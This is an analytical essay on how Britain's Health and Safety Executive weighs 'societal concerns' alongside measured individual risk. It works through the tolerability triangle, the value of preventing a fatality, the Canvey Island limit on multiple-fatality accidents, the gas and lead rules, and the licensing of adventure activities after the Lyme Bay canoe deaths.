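# Societal concerns as a reason to regulate beyond measured risk in UK safety policy

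## How British safety regulators decide what risk is tolerable

Safety regulators in Great Britain decide how strictly to control a dangerous activity mainly by asking how likely it is to kill or injure someone, but they also consider how society regards the danger. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, explained how it handles both questions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (R2P2, 2001). Under R2P2, a hazard may need tighter control because it raises "societal concerns", even if the chance of any one person dying is small. Roughly, this means that the hazard threatens society at large and could shake confidence in the institutions that protect people. The same issue arises with any technology that many people fear before anyone can measure its risk, such as advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors).

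### The Act of 1974 and what it asks of employers

HSE takes its powers from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Parliament passed the Act after a committee under Lord Robens had reviewed how the country dealt with danger at work. The committee concluded that piling up detailed rules, and hiring more inspectors to enforce them, would never make workplaces safe. Responsibility had to lie first with the people who create the risks. So under the Act employers and others in charge of work, whom HSE calls duty holders, must protect both their workers and the public. The law mostly states the result they must achieve and leaves the method to them. HSE inspects, serves notices, prosecutes and advises ministers on new legislation. (Until 2008 a separate Health and Safety Commission sat above it, which is why older documents speak of two bodies.)

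According to its website, HSE currently requires duty holders to get its consent before doing certain work "of societal concern" that could put people at high risk if managed badly.

HSE defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that it will harm someone in some stated way. A store of flammable liquid is always a hazard, but the risk depends on how much liquid there is, how the owner keeps it and who works nearby. Regulators usually act on the risk, since that is what good management can change, though British law does not require them to estimate a probability first. In 1993 the Court of Appeal ruled on a prosecution of the trustees of the Science Museum in London over legionella bacteria in the museum's cooling system. It held that "risks", in the section of the Act that protects the public, means the possibility of danger, so the prosecution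 did not have to prove actual danger. HSE cited the ruling to defend its practice, which some had challenged, of sometimes considering only the consequences when they would be very serious or their likelihood is very uncertain.

Nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so most of the duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading authority on that phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

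Duty holders must therefore take a precaution even when it costs somewhat more than it is worth. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over HSE's nuclear work, disregards their ability to pay when it judges whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as the standard is usually called.

Some lawyers dispute the gross disproportion test. In *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the law firm Burges Salmon cites *Baker v Quantum* (2011), in which the Supreme Court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton took up the objection in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), proposing that the law require only what is proportionate, given the level of risk and other factors. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the government promised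 to define the term in secondary legislation after consulting industry and trade unions, and aimed to finish by the end of the year. It also promised not to reduce the protection of workers and the public. It is unclear how far it can do both, since a simple test of proportionality appears to allow some precautions to be dropped that the current test requires.

### From nuclear power to every workplace

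The Act and the case law did not settle how large a risk must be before a regulator should forbid it outright. Sir Frank Layfield raised that question in his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power. He also wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

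HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in February 1988. It acknowledged that many experts thought the subject too difficult for the public, and that some thought open discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother people. HSE disagreed, arguing that people who have to bear a risk should make the final judgement on it, with the best technical advice available. HSE then published the comments it received, and an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point examined the document closely. HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

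That revised version already contained much of the later thinking about public attitudes. HSE observed that people seemed readier to tolerate sudden death from electricity at home, which then killed about 40 people a year, than a more insidious danger such as poisoning. It suggested that people might dread radiation in particular because they cannot feel it harming them, and because it can cause cancer and injure unborn children. It also recognised that some people object to certain activities on ethical grounds or doubt what experts tell them, and it did not treat any of these attitudes as errors for experts to correct. HSE thought that public discussion, representative institutions and the legal process should settle whether to run a major risk at all. On nuclear power, it dealt only with the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

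The term "societal concerns" came later, from a 1996 interdepartmental study prompted by Treasury worries about national spending on road and rail safety. HSE then began extending its nuclear method to every risk under the 1974 Act. It issued a discussion draft in 1999, received more than 150 responses and published the final text in 2001. By then, public alarm over BSE ("mad cow disease"), food and the railways had strengthened the demand for regulators to explain themselves. HSE stressed that the document describes its own decisions and is not guidance for duty holders, whose assessments it expects to be narrower than its own.

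### Three regions and the yearly risks that mark them

The framework depends on the distinction between "tolerable" and "acceptable". To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. A risk can be tolerable even if not everyone would agree to take it or to have it imposed on them.

HSE draws the scheme as an upside-down triangle, wide at the top, with three regions:

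- At the top is the unacceptable region. HSE would rule out an activity here whatever its benefits, unless the operator could change it enough to bring it down into the region below.
- In the middle is the tolerable region. The activity may go ahead, but the duty holder must keep reducing the risk until any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate.
- At the narrow bottom is the broadly acceptable region. Here HSE does not usually press for more, though the duty holder must keep the existing controls working.

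HSE sets the boundaries as yearly chances of death. The upper limit of the tolerable region is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, when someone else exposes them to a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. The 1992 nuclear document compares such figures with more familiar dangers of the time.

| Yearly chance of death | HSE's comparison in 1992 | Place in the 2001 framework |
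|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in high-risk groups within risky industries such as mining | Upper limit of tolerable risk for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Upper limit of tolerable risk for the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the very safest parts of industry | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1 in 1 million | Fire or explosion from gas at home | Boundary of the broadly acceptable region |
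| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | Broadly acceptable |

HSE compared a one-in-a-million chance to that of picking one particular grain out of a pound of sugar. The limit for workers, at the other end of the scale, is a high risk. A man of 20 in Britain then had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause, and a job at the limit would have slightly more than doubled that chance.

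HSE's numerical limits on risk are guidelines, and they matter less in everyday regulation than their fame suggests. HSE has proposed them only for a few kinds of risk, chiefly the risk of death. It expects duty holders to meet recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk, and turns to further risk assessment mainly where no good practice exists or where it thinks existing practice is inadequate. The estimates often concern a hypothetical person who is assumed to have a fixed relation to the hazard, so they do not predict what will happen to any real neighbour or employee.

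The triangle's vertical axis represents individual risk and societal concerns together, and HSE must consider both before it decides which region an activity belongs in. An activity can therefore sit high in the triangle even if any one person's yearly chance of death is low. But the thresholds in the table apply only to individual risk. Societal concern in general has no unit, and no rule exists for adding it to a probability, so HSE uses judgement when it moves a hazard up the triangle because of societal concern. The 1988 approach also allowed for such concern, since one of its tests was whether a risk was so great, "or the outcome so unacceptable", that society must refuse it altogether.

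### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Decisions in the middle region require comparing the cost of a precaution with the safety it provides. For large decisions, HSE makes this comparison in money. It assigns a sum, called the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), to each death that a measure would prevent on average. In the 2001 framework, the VPF is about £1 million.

The value of preventing a fatality is built up from the small amounts people would pay for small gains in safety. If an average person would pay £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million, and one fewer of them would be likely to die. Nobody knows beforehand who that person will be. The figure is not the price of a life, or the compensation a court would award to a bereaved family. People who would pay £10 for the small reduction might, without contradiction,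 refuse any sum to accept certain death.

Suppose a firm with 1,000 workers is considering a ventilation system that would cut each worker's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for ten years. The system would prevent a tenth of a death on average, a benefit worth £100,000 at £1 million per death, ignoring discounting. If it cost £90,000, the firm would clearly be expected to install it. If it cost £10 million, the firm could justifiably decline. At £300,000, the cost is three times the benefit, and whether that is grossly disproportionate is debatable because, as the UK government acknowledges, the law does not define the term. HSE considers the calculation but is not bound by it. The calculation can also omit societal concerns, since the amount people would pay for their own safety need not reflect their objections to who bears a risk or their distrust of the company that imposes it.

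### The framework's standing in 2026

HSE still uses its 2001 framework and states on its website that the principles have not changed. In July 2024 it still presented the document on its own site as a description of how it makes decisions. By June 2025 it was directing readers to a copy in the National Archives while it rewrote the framework as web pages, with no intention of changing the principles. It was also reviewing the separate ALARP guidelines for its inspectors, which date from 2001. In the preface to the original document, HSE promised to revise it as necessary to keep it "attuned to current needs", so a quarter of a century without any change of principle suggests either that HSE got the principles right or that nobody has wanted to reopen the debate.

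The pressure to change the framework comes from nuclear power, where it began. The Office for Nuclear Regulation places the tolerability of risk "at the heart of our framework" for regulatory decisions. The UK government argues that the nuclear sector has become too cautious in applying it. Its main example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, compared with the 2.6 millisieverts a year that the average person in the UK receives from all sources.

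In March 2026 the government announced an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector, and gave it until June. One of the panel's questions was whether the concepts in the 2001 framework are enough to balance nuclear risks, "both societal and individual", against the technology's benefits. Another was whether ONR should presume that any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is already ALARP, unless there are compelling reasons to think otherwise. That presumption could leave ONR less room to consider societal concerns, depending on whether public disquiet counts as a compelling reason.

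ONR was to take account of the panel's findings in its Safety Assessment Principles, the standards its inspectors use to judge a nuclear operator's safety case. It opened a consultation on the principles with *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September, and ONR planned to publish the final version of the principles in December. The government excluded HSE's framework, including its numerical boundaries, from the panel's remit because regulators of other industries depend on it to make consistent decisions.

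## What the 2001 framework says about societal concerns

The 2001 framework, which the government left unchanged in 2026, draws on HSE's review of research into how people perceive risk. HSE concluded that hazards provoke two broad kinds of concern. Individual concerns are about what a hazard might do to a person, their family and the things they value. People often choose to run high risks, but they accept far less risk when someone else imposes it and they have little control over it. Societal concerns are "the risks or threats from hazards which impact on society" and which could, if realised, have "adverse repercussions" for the institutions meant to protect people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. HSE's typical examples are nuclear power, railway travel and genetic modification.

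HSE defines an individual concern as a way of seeing a hazard, which exists as soon as somebody worries, but it defines a societal concern as a threat, which can exist before anybody worries. HSE could therefore find a societal concern in a chemical store that the neighbours had never heard of, because an explosion there would cause an outcry. Elsewhere in the document, HSE uses the term in its ordinary sense, to mean what people think about a hazard. *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, which HSE later commissioned to put the idea on a sounder footing, calls it "nebulous" and concedes that it means different things to different people.

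### The hazards that worry a whole society

HSE lists some features that these hazards often share. A single accident could kill many people, and most of us cannot judge the danger by intuition. The hazard may threaten children or other vulnerable groups. Often the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit, and some of them may not have been born yet. HSE argues that people are more averse to such risks and so more likely to insist on strict regulation. Familiar hazards that people choose for themselves, and that harm them one at a time, do not usually raise societal concern, though the state may still regulate them, as it does bungee jumping.

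The list describes features of hazards that tend to alarm people, and it is not a test. HSE does not say how many of the features a hazard must have, or what follows if a hazard has all of them but the public is not concerned.

HSE has a separate concern that after a disaster people might stop trusting the company responsible, the regulator and the government, "even if current provisions and arrangements were very good". It takes this possibility seriously however remote the disaster is. On this view, a train crash kills passengers and also leaves everyone else less willing to believe the next assurance that the railway is safe. HSE calls decisions about such hazards "intensely political" and expects to explain them case by case. A prime consideration is how much money and effort to spend on control, compared with the total harm society would suffer.

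### Dread, distrust, inequity and ethical objection

Four grounds for public concern recur through the document, and they carry very different weight, with dread carrying the least. HSE mentions death from "a dreaded cause, eg cancer" when explaining why it finds societal concerns hard to measure. To add up different kinds of harm, a regulator would need to know how much worse such a death is than another, or how a child's death compares with an elderly person's, and HSE reports that no generally agreed values exist. The one practical effect of dread is that HSE doubles the value of preventing a fatality when the cause is cancer. But HSE never treats dread alone as a reason to call a risk intolerable.

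Distrust matters more to HSE, partly because it helps to explain why good risk assessments so often fail to reassure people. HSE describes a theory that minds and cultures shape the concept of risk, so what people call a risk may include how far they trust the company and its regulator. Experts must also make assumptions, such as what their study should cover, and people who reject those assumptions may reject the result, however good the science. HSE's example is the controversy over a proposal to dispose of the Brent Spar oil platform in the ocean.

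The 2001 framework also gives a more practical reason for caring about trust. Someone who refuses to travel by car or plane may lose a job or a promotion, and someone who fears food additives can avoid them only at great expense. Most people also can't test a new chemical themselves, so they have to rely on experts, whose standing suffers each time the media expose a dispute between them or new evidence makes them revise an estimate. HSE concludes that people increasingly depend on bodies like itself for reassurance, and that it must earn their trust.

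HSE ties inequity more closely to the limits of tolerable risk. It observes that people increasingly want justification for risks that fall on some more than others, such as those from a chemical plant or a waste site, and for toxic waste that could threaten later generations. In discussing the limit of tolerable risk, HSE says that society can be "seized by hazards" that pose a low average risk but could fall unfairly on the young, the elderly or the especially susceptible. Equity may also affect its final judgement on whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate.

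HSE reports that people now routinely ask regulators to consider ethics, and that techniques for doing so are at an early stage. It later criticises decisions based only on costs and benefits, because some people believe that certain hazards are morally unacceptable however favourable the balance. HSE does not endorse this belief or promise to act on it in either passage.

The 2001 framework gives public concern real force only late in the document, where HSE accepts that a risk may be intolerable because nobody can allay the concern about it, even if experts think the controls are adequate. HSE gives two reasons why society might disagree with the experts. Most people may believe that operators will not always observe the precautions, which is a form of distrust. Or they may doubt that anyone should run the risk at all, which will often be an ethical objection. HSE does not mention dread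 or inequity here, so a fear of cancer or a complaint of unfairness would presumably count only if it led to one of those two doubts. Even when the concern cannot be allayed, HSE undertakes only to consider a ban.

### From public complaint to licence

A public belief that something is wrong can be enough to bring an issue to HSE's attention. HSE lists it among the usual routes, along with accident statistics, news of a new technology and political moves abroad. Because the 1974 Act protects the public as well as workers, people also press HSE to deal with golf courses, riding establishments and pop concerts, sometimes because no other public body has suitable powers. When the public believes there is a problem but HSE's analysis does not show one, HSE sometimes publishes a discussion document in the hope of finding an option that both sides can accept.

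Next, HSE estimates the individual risks and identifies the associated societal concerns. For a familiar workplace hazard, it looks mainly at individual risk. For a new and unfamiliar hazard, where an accident would provoke a political response, the extent of public concern is likely to be "a major consideration" in whether to regulate. Experts first estimate the risk scientifically, and how to take public perceptions into account is then decided separately, in the policy process.

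HSE gives more weight to a hazard's consequences, relative to their probability, when the hazard is likely to raise societal concerns, such as one that could affect future generations or cause a major explosion in a built-up area. Suppose that two factories each cause one death a century on average, one through occasional falls and the other through an explosion that would kill 50 people once in 5,000 years. The expected number of deaths is the same, but HSE would treat the explosion as more serious.

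HSE can also expect duty holders to control a hazard whose risk is extremely low if it raises societal concern. It expects them to control every significant hazard, and it calls a hazard insignificant only if the risk is extremely low and the hazard raises no societal concern.

HSE then chooses among legal instruments, which it considers in a fixed order from the lightest to the most demanding.

| Instrument | What it asks of duty holders |
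|---|---|
| General duties under the 1974 Act and the management regulations of 1999 | Assess the risks and take reasonably practicable precautions |
| Guidance | Nothing binding; it describes good practice |
| Approved Code of Practice | Follow the code, or be ready to prove in court that another method met the law |
| Goal-setting regulations | Achieve a stated objective by a method of their own choice |
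| Specific or prescriptive regulations | Meet a set standard or stop a named activity |
| Notification, safety case or licence | Tell HSE about the hazard, show that the controls are adequate, or get permission to operate |

Societal concerns can justify each step up this ladder. HSE says the general duties are not enough where such concerns call for explicit action "politically or to allay public fears". It says guidance is not enough if the need to address them "requires more", and it repeats that phrase for codes of practice and goal-setting regulations. It never explains how to tell when a concern requires more. Other reasons for taking the same steps, such as a poor record of compliance, are easier to check.

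HSE generally treats the instruments in the bottom row as a last resort because they take up so many resources. It used them for young people's adventure activities after four canoeists died at Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historic death rate was low. HSE also believes that moving to stricter instruments usually works, because people accept that someone is controlling the risk once the rules are strict enough. It gives this as one reason why outright bans are rare.

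### Gas in rented homes and young people in lead works

The framework gives two short examples in which societal concern mattered even though the danger was either small on average or could be controlled in other ways. In the late 1990s, according to HSE, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed 1 person in 1,510,000 each year in Great Britain. That is below the one-in-a-million level HSE treats as broadly acceptable, although it means about 38 deaths a year in a population of about 57 million. Gas deaths still caused societal concern, particularly when landlords had avoided the cost of simple safety checks and endangered their tenants, who were often young. HSE says such concerns in effect "override" the average risk.

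HSE made a modest response, taking firm enforcement action where appropriate and publicising the need for annual checks. The Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998 require landlords to have gas appliances and flues checked at least once every 12 months and to give tenants a record of the check.

The gas example proves less than HSE suggests. The average risk covers everyone in the country, including homeowners with well-kept boilers. If half of the deaths were among 500,000 tenants whose landlords skipped the checks, each of those tenants would face a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 26,000. That is well inside the tolerable region, and a cheap annual check is plainly reasonably practicable. Under HSE's own conventions, particularly vulnerable groups should be assessed separately where a general assessment would miss them, so an estimate of individual risk for these tenants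 could have led to the same action. The estimate would still leave out the unfairness of a landlord saving money at a tenant's risk.

One of the framework's examples is the Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998, which barred women of reproductive capacity and people under 18 from certain jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and battery manufacture. HSE presents the rule on young people as one of very few outright bans in its field that rest on societal concerns. It built on older restrictions that had been mainly ethical. By 1998 there was a medical argument for excluding the women, since scientists knew that lead endangers a foetus more than an adult. For the young people, HSE cites a public consultation, which confirmed that people were still concerned about them doing this work.

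Employers are still under the same ban, which *The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 2002* (2002) kept when it replaced the earlier version. A schedule to the Regulations lists the forbidden jobs, which include smelting material that is at least 5 per cent lead, handling lead oxides, casting lead for batteries, and cleaning the places where this work is done.

HSE's spring 2026 consultation, *The Control of Lead at Work Regulations (2002)* (2026), proposed stricter limits for lead in workers' blood. Employers must currently take most workers off lead work when their blood reaches 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre, and 16- and 17-year-olds at 50. HSE proposes a common limit of 30 from October 2027 and 15 from October 2029, which it considers low enough to protect workers of any age. (Women of reproductive capacity would have a limit of 7.5.) HSE would still keep young people as a separate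 legal category to preserve the ban.

This makes the reasons for the ban harder to identify. If the new limit protects a 17-year-old in a scrapyard, one might ask why it would not protect one in a battery factory. HSE's safety argument is that excessive exposure can harm a developing brain, and that employers must allow for the inexperience and immaturity of young workers, who may be less careful about washing off lead dust. But as health protection improves for everyone, more of the case for the ban rests on the old objection that such work is unsuitable for young people.

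### Fifty deaths in one accident

The framework sets a numerical limit for only one kind of societal concern, societal risk, which is the risk of many deaths in a single event. HSE worked out the limit using FN-curves, graphs that show how often an accident might kill N or more people, for each value of N. Analysts can use these curves to compare an industrial site with the natural disasters that society already lives with.

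A curve cannot show where tolerable risk ends, so HSE based its limit on a real case. Many people lived around industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE used that judgement to set its criterion, under which the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

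Suppose that 10,000 people live near a chemical works and that the accident would kill exactly 50 of them. A neighbour picked at random would have a 1 in 200 chance of dying if it happened. At the limit, the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 5,000, so that neighbour's yearly chance of being killed by it is 1 in 200 multiplied by 1 in 5,000, or 1 in a million. The table shows the same calculation for other populations.

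| People living nearby | Chance that a given neighbour dies if the accident happens | Average yearly chance of death at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The same works can therefore pose a risk at the limit of what is tolerable for society, even though the risk to its average neighbour is low enough to border on broadly acceptable. People next to the fence may face a much higher risk than the average, which HSE would judge separately. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. At £1 million per death, removing the danger altogether would be worth £10,000 a year, which is not enough to employ one safety engineer. Yet if the expected frequency rose slightly, HSE would expect the company to reduce it or stop, unless there were exceptional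 reasons to let the works continue.

The figure relies heavily on one political decision about one place. HSE describes Canvey Island as evidence of what "society was prepared to tolerate", but ministers made the judgement, and they were judging a site that already existed. HSE itself is cautious about the figure, noting in 2001 that some of its criteria for multiple deaths were under review and might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

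HSE is stricter about new development near chemical sites than about existing development. It advises planning authorities against most significant housing developments near a site if a hypothetical resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million. Below 1 in a million it does not object on safety grounds, and between the two figures it looks more closely at the size of the development and the people who would live there. Schools, hospitals and old people's homes have somewhat different criteria. HSE justifies its stricter approach to new development by cost, since refusing permission for new houses is cheap compared with making an old site safer.

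### The limits HSE sets on public concern

HSE acknowledges that alarm can be mistaken or short-lived. It complains that the media often report risks in fragments and uncritically, and that regulators then come under pressure to act fast in response to graphic images. It argues that "regulating slavishly" at such moments is not the answer, and that rules made for concerns that prove transitory carry "heavy penalties".

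HSE can identify a passing fear only "with hindsight", and by then it may have made the rule. Two other policies in the document make such a rule hard to undo. When HSE reviews a decision, it can treat an existing standard as out of date because societal concern has changed. But it also undertakes, wherever possible, to improve standards or at least maintain them. HSE can therefore raise a standard when concern grows more easily than it can lower one when concern fades.

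HSE also declines to settle arguments that are only partly about safety. People who oppose a new airport may talk about danger when their main objection is a spoilt view or a fall in the value of their houses. HSE classes these as disputes over who gains and who loses. It may advise leaving the whole matter to the political system, or it may deal only with the safeguards and leave the larger decision to others, as with nuclear power.

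That seems to clash with its readiness to consider a ban when people doubt that anyone should run a risk. HSE's answer is that "existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms" must establish the view of society as a whole. Newspaper headlines would not do this, and presumably neither would an opinion poll. In practice, though, HSE has accepted something weaker than the view of a majority. For both lead and adventure activities, it relied on public consultations, whose respondents choose themselves. *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, another report for HSE, points out that society consists of diverse groups whose concerns commonly conflict. A consultation can show that some of those groups feel strongly, but not what society as a whole thinks.

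The limit is much clearer for companies. To address societal concerns, duty holders need only carry out the measures that HSE has set out in regulations and the accompanying guidance. A chemical company does not have to survey its neighbours about their fears or guess how ministers would react to an explosion. This keeps the law predictable and leaves HSE and ministers to decide which public concerns count.

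### Is societal concern a name for official blame?

HSE is one of the institutions that its definition is meant to protect. A sceptic could say that a societal concern is whatever would embarrass a minister or a regulator, and that industry pays for precautions that mainly benefit officials. *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, by the political scientist Christopher Hood (2002), could be used to support this view. It discusses the growth of the "risk industry" alongside the older importance of blame in politics. One of its cases is the ban on beef on the bone. The newly elected Labour government had seen ministers in the previous government blamed for rash assurances that beef was safe, and it introduced the ban to avoid similar blame. Public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it began.

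Ministers there were guarding against blame before anything had gone wrong. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish this anticipatory behaviour from attempts to escape blame afterwards. HSE's worry about lost confidence looks anticipatory, because HSE wants regulators to consider how a disaster would damage their own standing while it is still a remote possibility.

Blame is also a poor guide to danger. Hood notes that American voters blamed politicians for airline accidents after the government deregulated the industry, even though accidents were becoming rarer. He also cites a British poll on the railway crisis of 2000, in which 42% of respondents held the previous Conservative government greatly to blame. Hood suggests that if the Conservatives had still been in office, politicians would have shared the blame with the private operators instead of passing it to them. If so, the repercussions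 for the government depended partly on which party was in power. Read literally, HSE's definition would then make the same railway a greater societal concern under one party than under another, but the party in power cannot be a reason to require different brakes or signals.

There is a good reply to part of this. Most people cannot check a reactor or a gas boiler for themselves, so they need a regulator they can trust. They are worse off when they stop trusting it, because they may ignore sound warnings or refuse useful technology. HSE also compares the cost of control with the harm to society, and does not mention harm to ministers. Its list of common features covers children, uneven burdens and mass death, which would all matter even if nobody in government were ever blamed.

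HSE's openness is harder to interpret. HSE published its reasoning and invited criticism, whereas an agency that wanted only to protect itself might prefer to keep its reasoning private. But a published procedure is also useful to officials after a disaster, because they can show that they followed it. Similarly, HSE's habit of sending disputes about fairness to Parliament respects the authority of elected politicians but also shifts the blame to them.

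One way to test a decision is to ask whether it would still make sense if no official could be blamed for the outcome. The ban on young people in lead works passes, and so does action against landlords who skip gas checks, because both protect people who are badly placed to protect themselves. The limit on accidents that kill 50 people is more doubtful. There is a reason to treat such a disaster as worse than 50 separate deaths, because it can overwhelm hospitals and devastate a town. But HSE took the figure from what ministers were willing to accept at Canvey Island, and those ministers would have had to answer for an accident there. The framework doesn't show how much of the limit reflects the extra harm and how much reflects the extra blame.

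## Licensing adventure activities after the Lyme Bay deaths

Ministers decided to license adventure activities for young people after four teenagers had died in Lyme Bay, whereas at Canvey Island they were judging an accident that had not happened. HSE uses the licensing case in its 2001 framework to show how societal factors "can sometimes dominate" individual risk and cost-benefit analysis.

### A two-hour canoe trip

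On 22 March 1993, eight pupils and a teacher from Southway school in Plymouth set out from Lyme Regis, in Dorset, with two instructors from the St Albans Centre, a commercial activity centre. They planned to canoe two miles across Lyme Bay to Charmouth and back, a trip that should have taken less than two hours. Most of the group had never sat in a canoe before that week. According to *Fatal catalogue of 'simple errors'* in the education magazine Tes, the teacher capsized five times within minutes. While one instructor was helping him, the wind blew everyone else out to sea. Within 20 minutes all but one of their canoes had overturned. The pupils clung to the last one in 9°C water, without gloves or headgear.

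The centre's handyman, who was due to meet them at Charmouth, reported them missing at 12.25 pm. The manager, Joseph Stoddart, went to look for them himself and did not call the coastguard until 3.07 pm. By then the last canoe had sunk, and a fishing boat had radioed that it had seen an empty one. The coastguard made further errors. Simon Dunne, Claire Langley, Dean Sayer and Rachel Walker, aged 16 and 17, died.

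The weather only partly explains the deaths. That morning the manager of a council centre in Lyme Regis looked at the sea and kept his group inside the harbour to practise capsizing. The local MP described this in a Commons debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 January 1995 vol 253 cc590-633*).

Nine months before the deaths, two instructors wrote to warn Peter Kite, managing director of the firm that owned St Albans, that he might have to explain why someone's child was not coming home. They had resigned after five weeks, and said the centre provided no flares, tow-ropes or first-aid kits and put too many children in the care of each instructor. A trade body, the British Activity Holidays Association, had also inspected the centre, but its inspection did not prevent the deaths.

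In December 1994 a jury at Winchester Crown Court found Kite and the company, OLL Ltd, guilty of manslaughter. The Law Gazette reported that OLL was the first company convicted of homicide in English law, and Kite the first director given an immediate prison sentence for manslaughter arising from running a business. The court fined the company £60,000 and sentenced Kite to three years in prison. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdicts but cut his sentence by a year, as The Herald reported in *Canoe tragedy manager has sentence cut*. Stoddart, also charged with manslaughter, was not convicted.

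### How ministers changed their minds

The convictions showed that existing law could punish a negligent centre, but the law had not stopped the centre from operating. For nearly two years the government thought existing law was enough. In March 1994 the education minister Eric Forth told the Commons that further requirements could raise costs and deter centres from offering activities. Ministers preferred a voluntary scheme, guidance to schools and HSE inspections. David Jamieson, the Labour MP who represented the bereaved parents, complained in a Commons motion, *Safety In Outdoor Education* (1994), that HSE would inspect only 100 of more than 3,000 centres.

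HSE eventually examined 192 centres and published its results in January 1995. Most were satisfactory or better, but about one in ten gave cause for concern. Thirteen per cent had not assessed the risks of their outdoor activities, and 8 per cent had no procedures or equipment for emergencies. The centres had reported 50 of the 107 accidents that the law required them to report. Jamieson estimated that about 300 centres nationally fell below standard, which assumes that the 192 were typical.

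The trial judge, Mr Justice Ognall, had meanwhile said that the danger was "too obvious to be left to the inadequate vagaries of self-regulation". He had details of the disaster sent to ministers, according to The Independent's *Boss is jailed over canoe deaths*. The committee meant to set up the voluntary scheme also told ministers that a statutory one would be better. When Jamieson came second in the ballot that gives backbench MPs time for their own Bills, Forth announced that the government would support him.

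The result was the Activity Centres (Young Persons' Safety) Act 1995, which left the details to regulations. At ministers' request, the Health and Safety Commission consulted the public on them. In its consultation document, the Commission acknowledged that few people had died in the past and that the law normally reserves licensing for work that could put large numbers of people at high risk if badly managed, such as making explosives, running nuclear installations or some work with asbestos. Respondents still wanted the controls, and the Adventure Activities Licensing Regulations came into force in April 1996, making canoeing centres subject to the strictest of HSE's regulatory options.

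HSE says the consultation "confirmed the desire for new controls". The consultation is weaker evidence of that desire than HSE suggests, because ministers had already promised Parliament a licensing scheme and were consulting on how it should work.

Under the scheme, anyone who takes payment for providing climbing, caving, trekking or watersports to people under 18 needs a licence, and an inspector visits before they get one. The scheme exempts schools teaching their own pupils, voluntary groups providing activities for their own members, and activities where a parent accompanies the young person. A not-for-profit company, Tourism Quality Services, was the first licensing authority. HSE took over that role in 2007 and kept the company on as a contractor.

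### What the average death rate leaves out

Nobody had collected national figures on deaths at activity centres. Anthony Steen, a Conservative MP who doubted the need for the Bill, made his own list. It included nine children killed in Britain in about ten years: four at Land's End in 1985, one on a night walk in 1992 and the four at Lyme Bay. The list was probably incomplete, since the Labour spokesman Peter Kilfoyle said four other children had died in outdoor pursuits in 1993 alone.

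Still, the risk was small. If each of the 3,000 centres took 300 children a year, a cautious figure given Jamieson's estimate of "hundreds, if not thousands", there would have been 900,000 visits a year. With about one death a year on Steen's list, the chance of death would be roughly 1 in a million per visit, similar to the yearly risk that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Steen pointed out that 180 children under 16 died in accidents at home each year. Mark Wolfson, who chaired a trust that ran a centre, said that more children were killed or injured on the roads to and from centres than at the centres themselves.

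Parents were right to worry that they could not tell a good centre from a bad one, though it was a mistake to conclude from Lyme Bay that activity centres were generally dangerous. Jamieson argued that a teacher who visits a centre can see whether the rooms are clean but can't assess the instructors. In a letter that its MP read to the Commons, a Bristol school said few teachers would know that a particular canoeing certificate did not qualify someone to lead eight pupils on moderately rough water. Even if they knew, the school booked about 14 months ahead, and the qualified staff might have left by the time of the trip.

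An average death rate can't help a parent choose a centre, because it describes centres in general. Uncertainty about which centres were safe also hurt well-run ones. Many reported that business had fallen by up to a third, and the council centre that had kept its pupils in the harbour shut down, partly because fewer people were using such centres. A reliable licence could benefit both parents and well-run centres even if it never prevented a death.

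The average also hides negligence. If all nine deaths had happened at the worst tenth of centres, a child there would have faced a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per visit, ten times the average. As with gas in rented homes, that is high enough for the law to require cheap or easy precautions, such as carrying a few flares and calling the coastguard early. However, this is mainly an argument for enforcing the 1974 Act, which already required reasonable precautions. It supports licensing only if inspectors could not easily find the bad centres, which was true in 1995, when no register existed and the figure of 3,000 was itself a guess.

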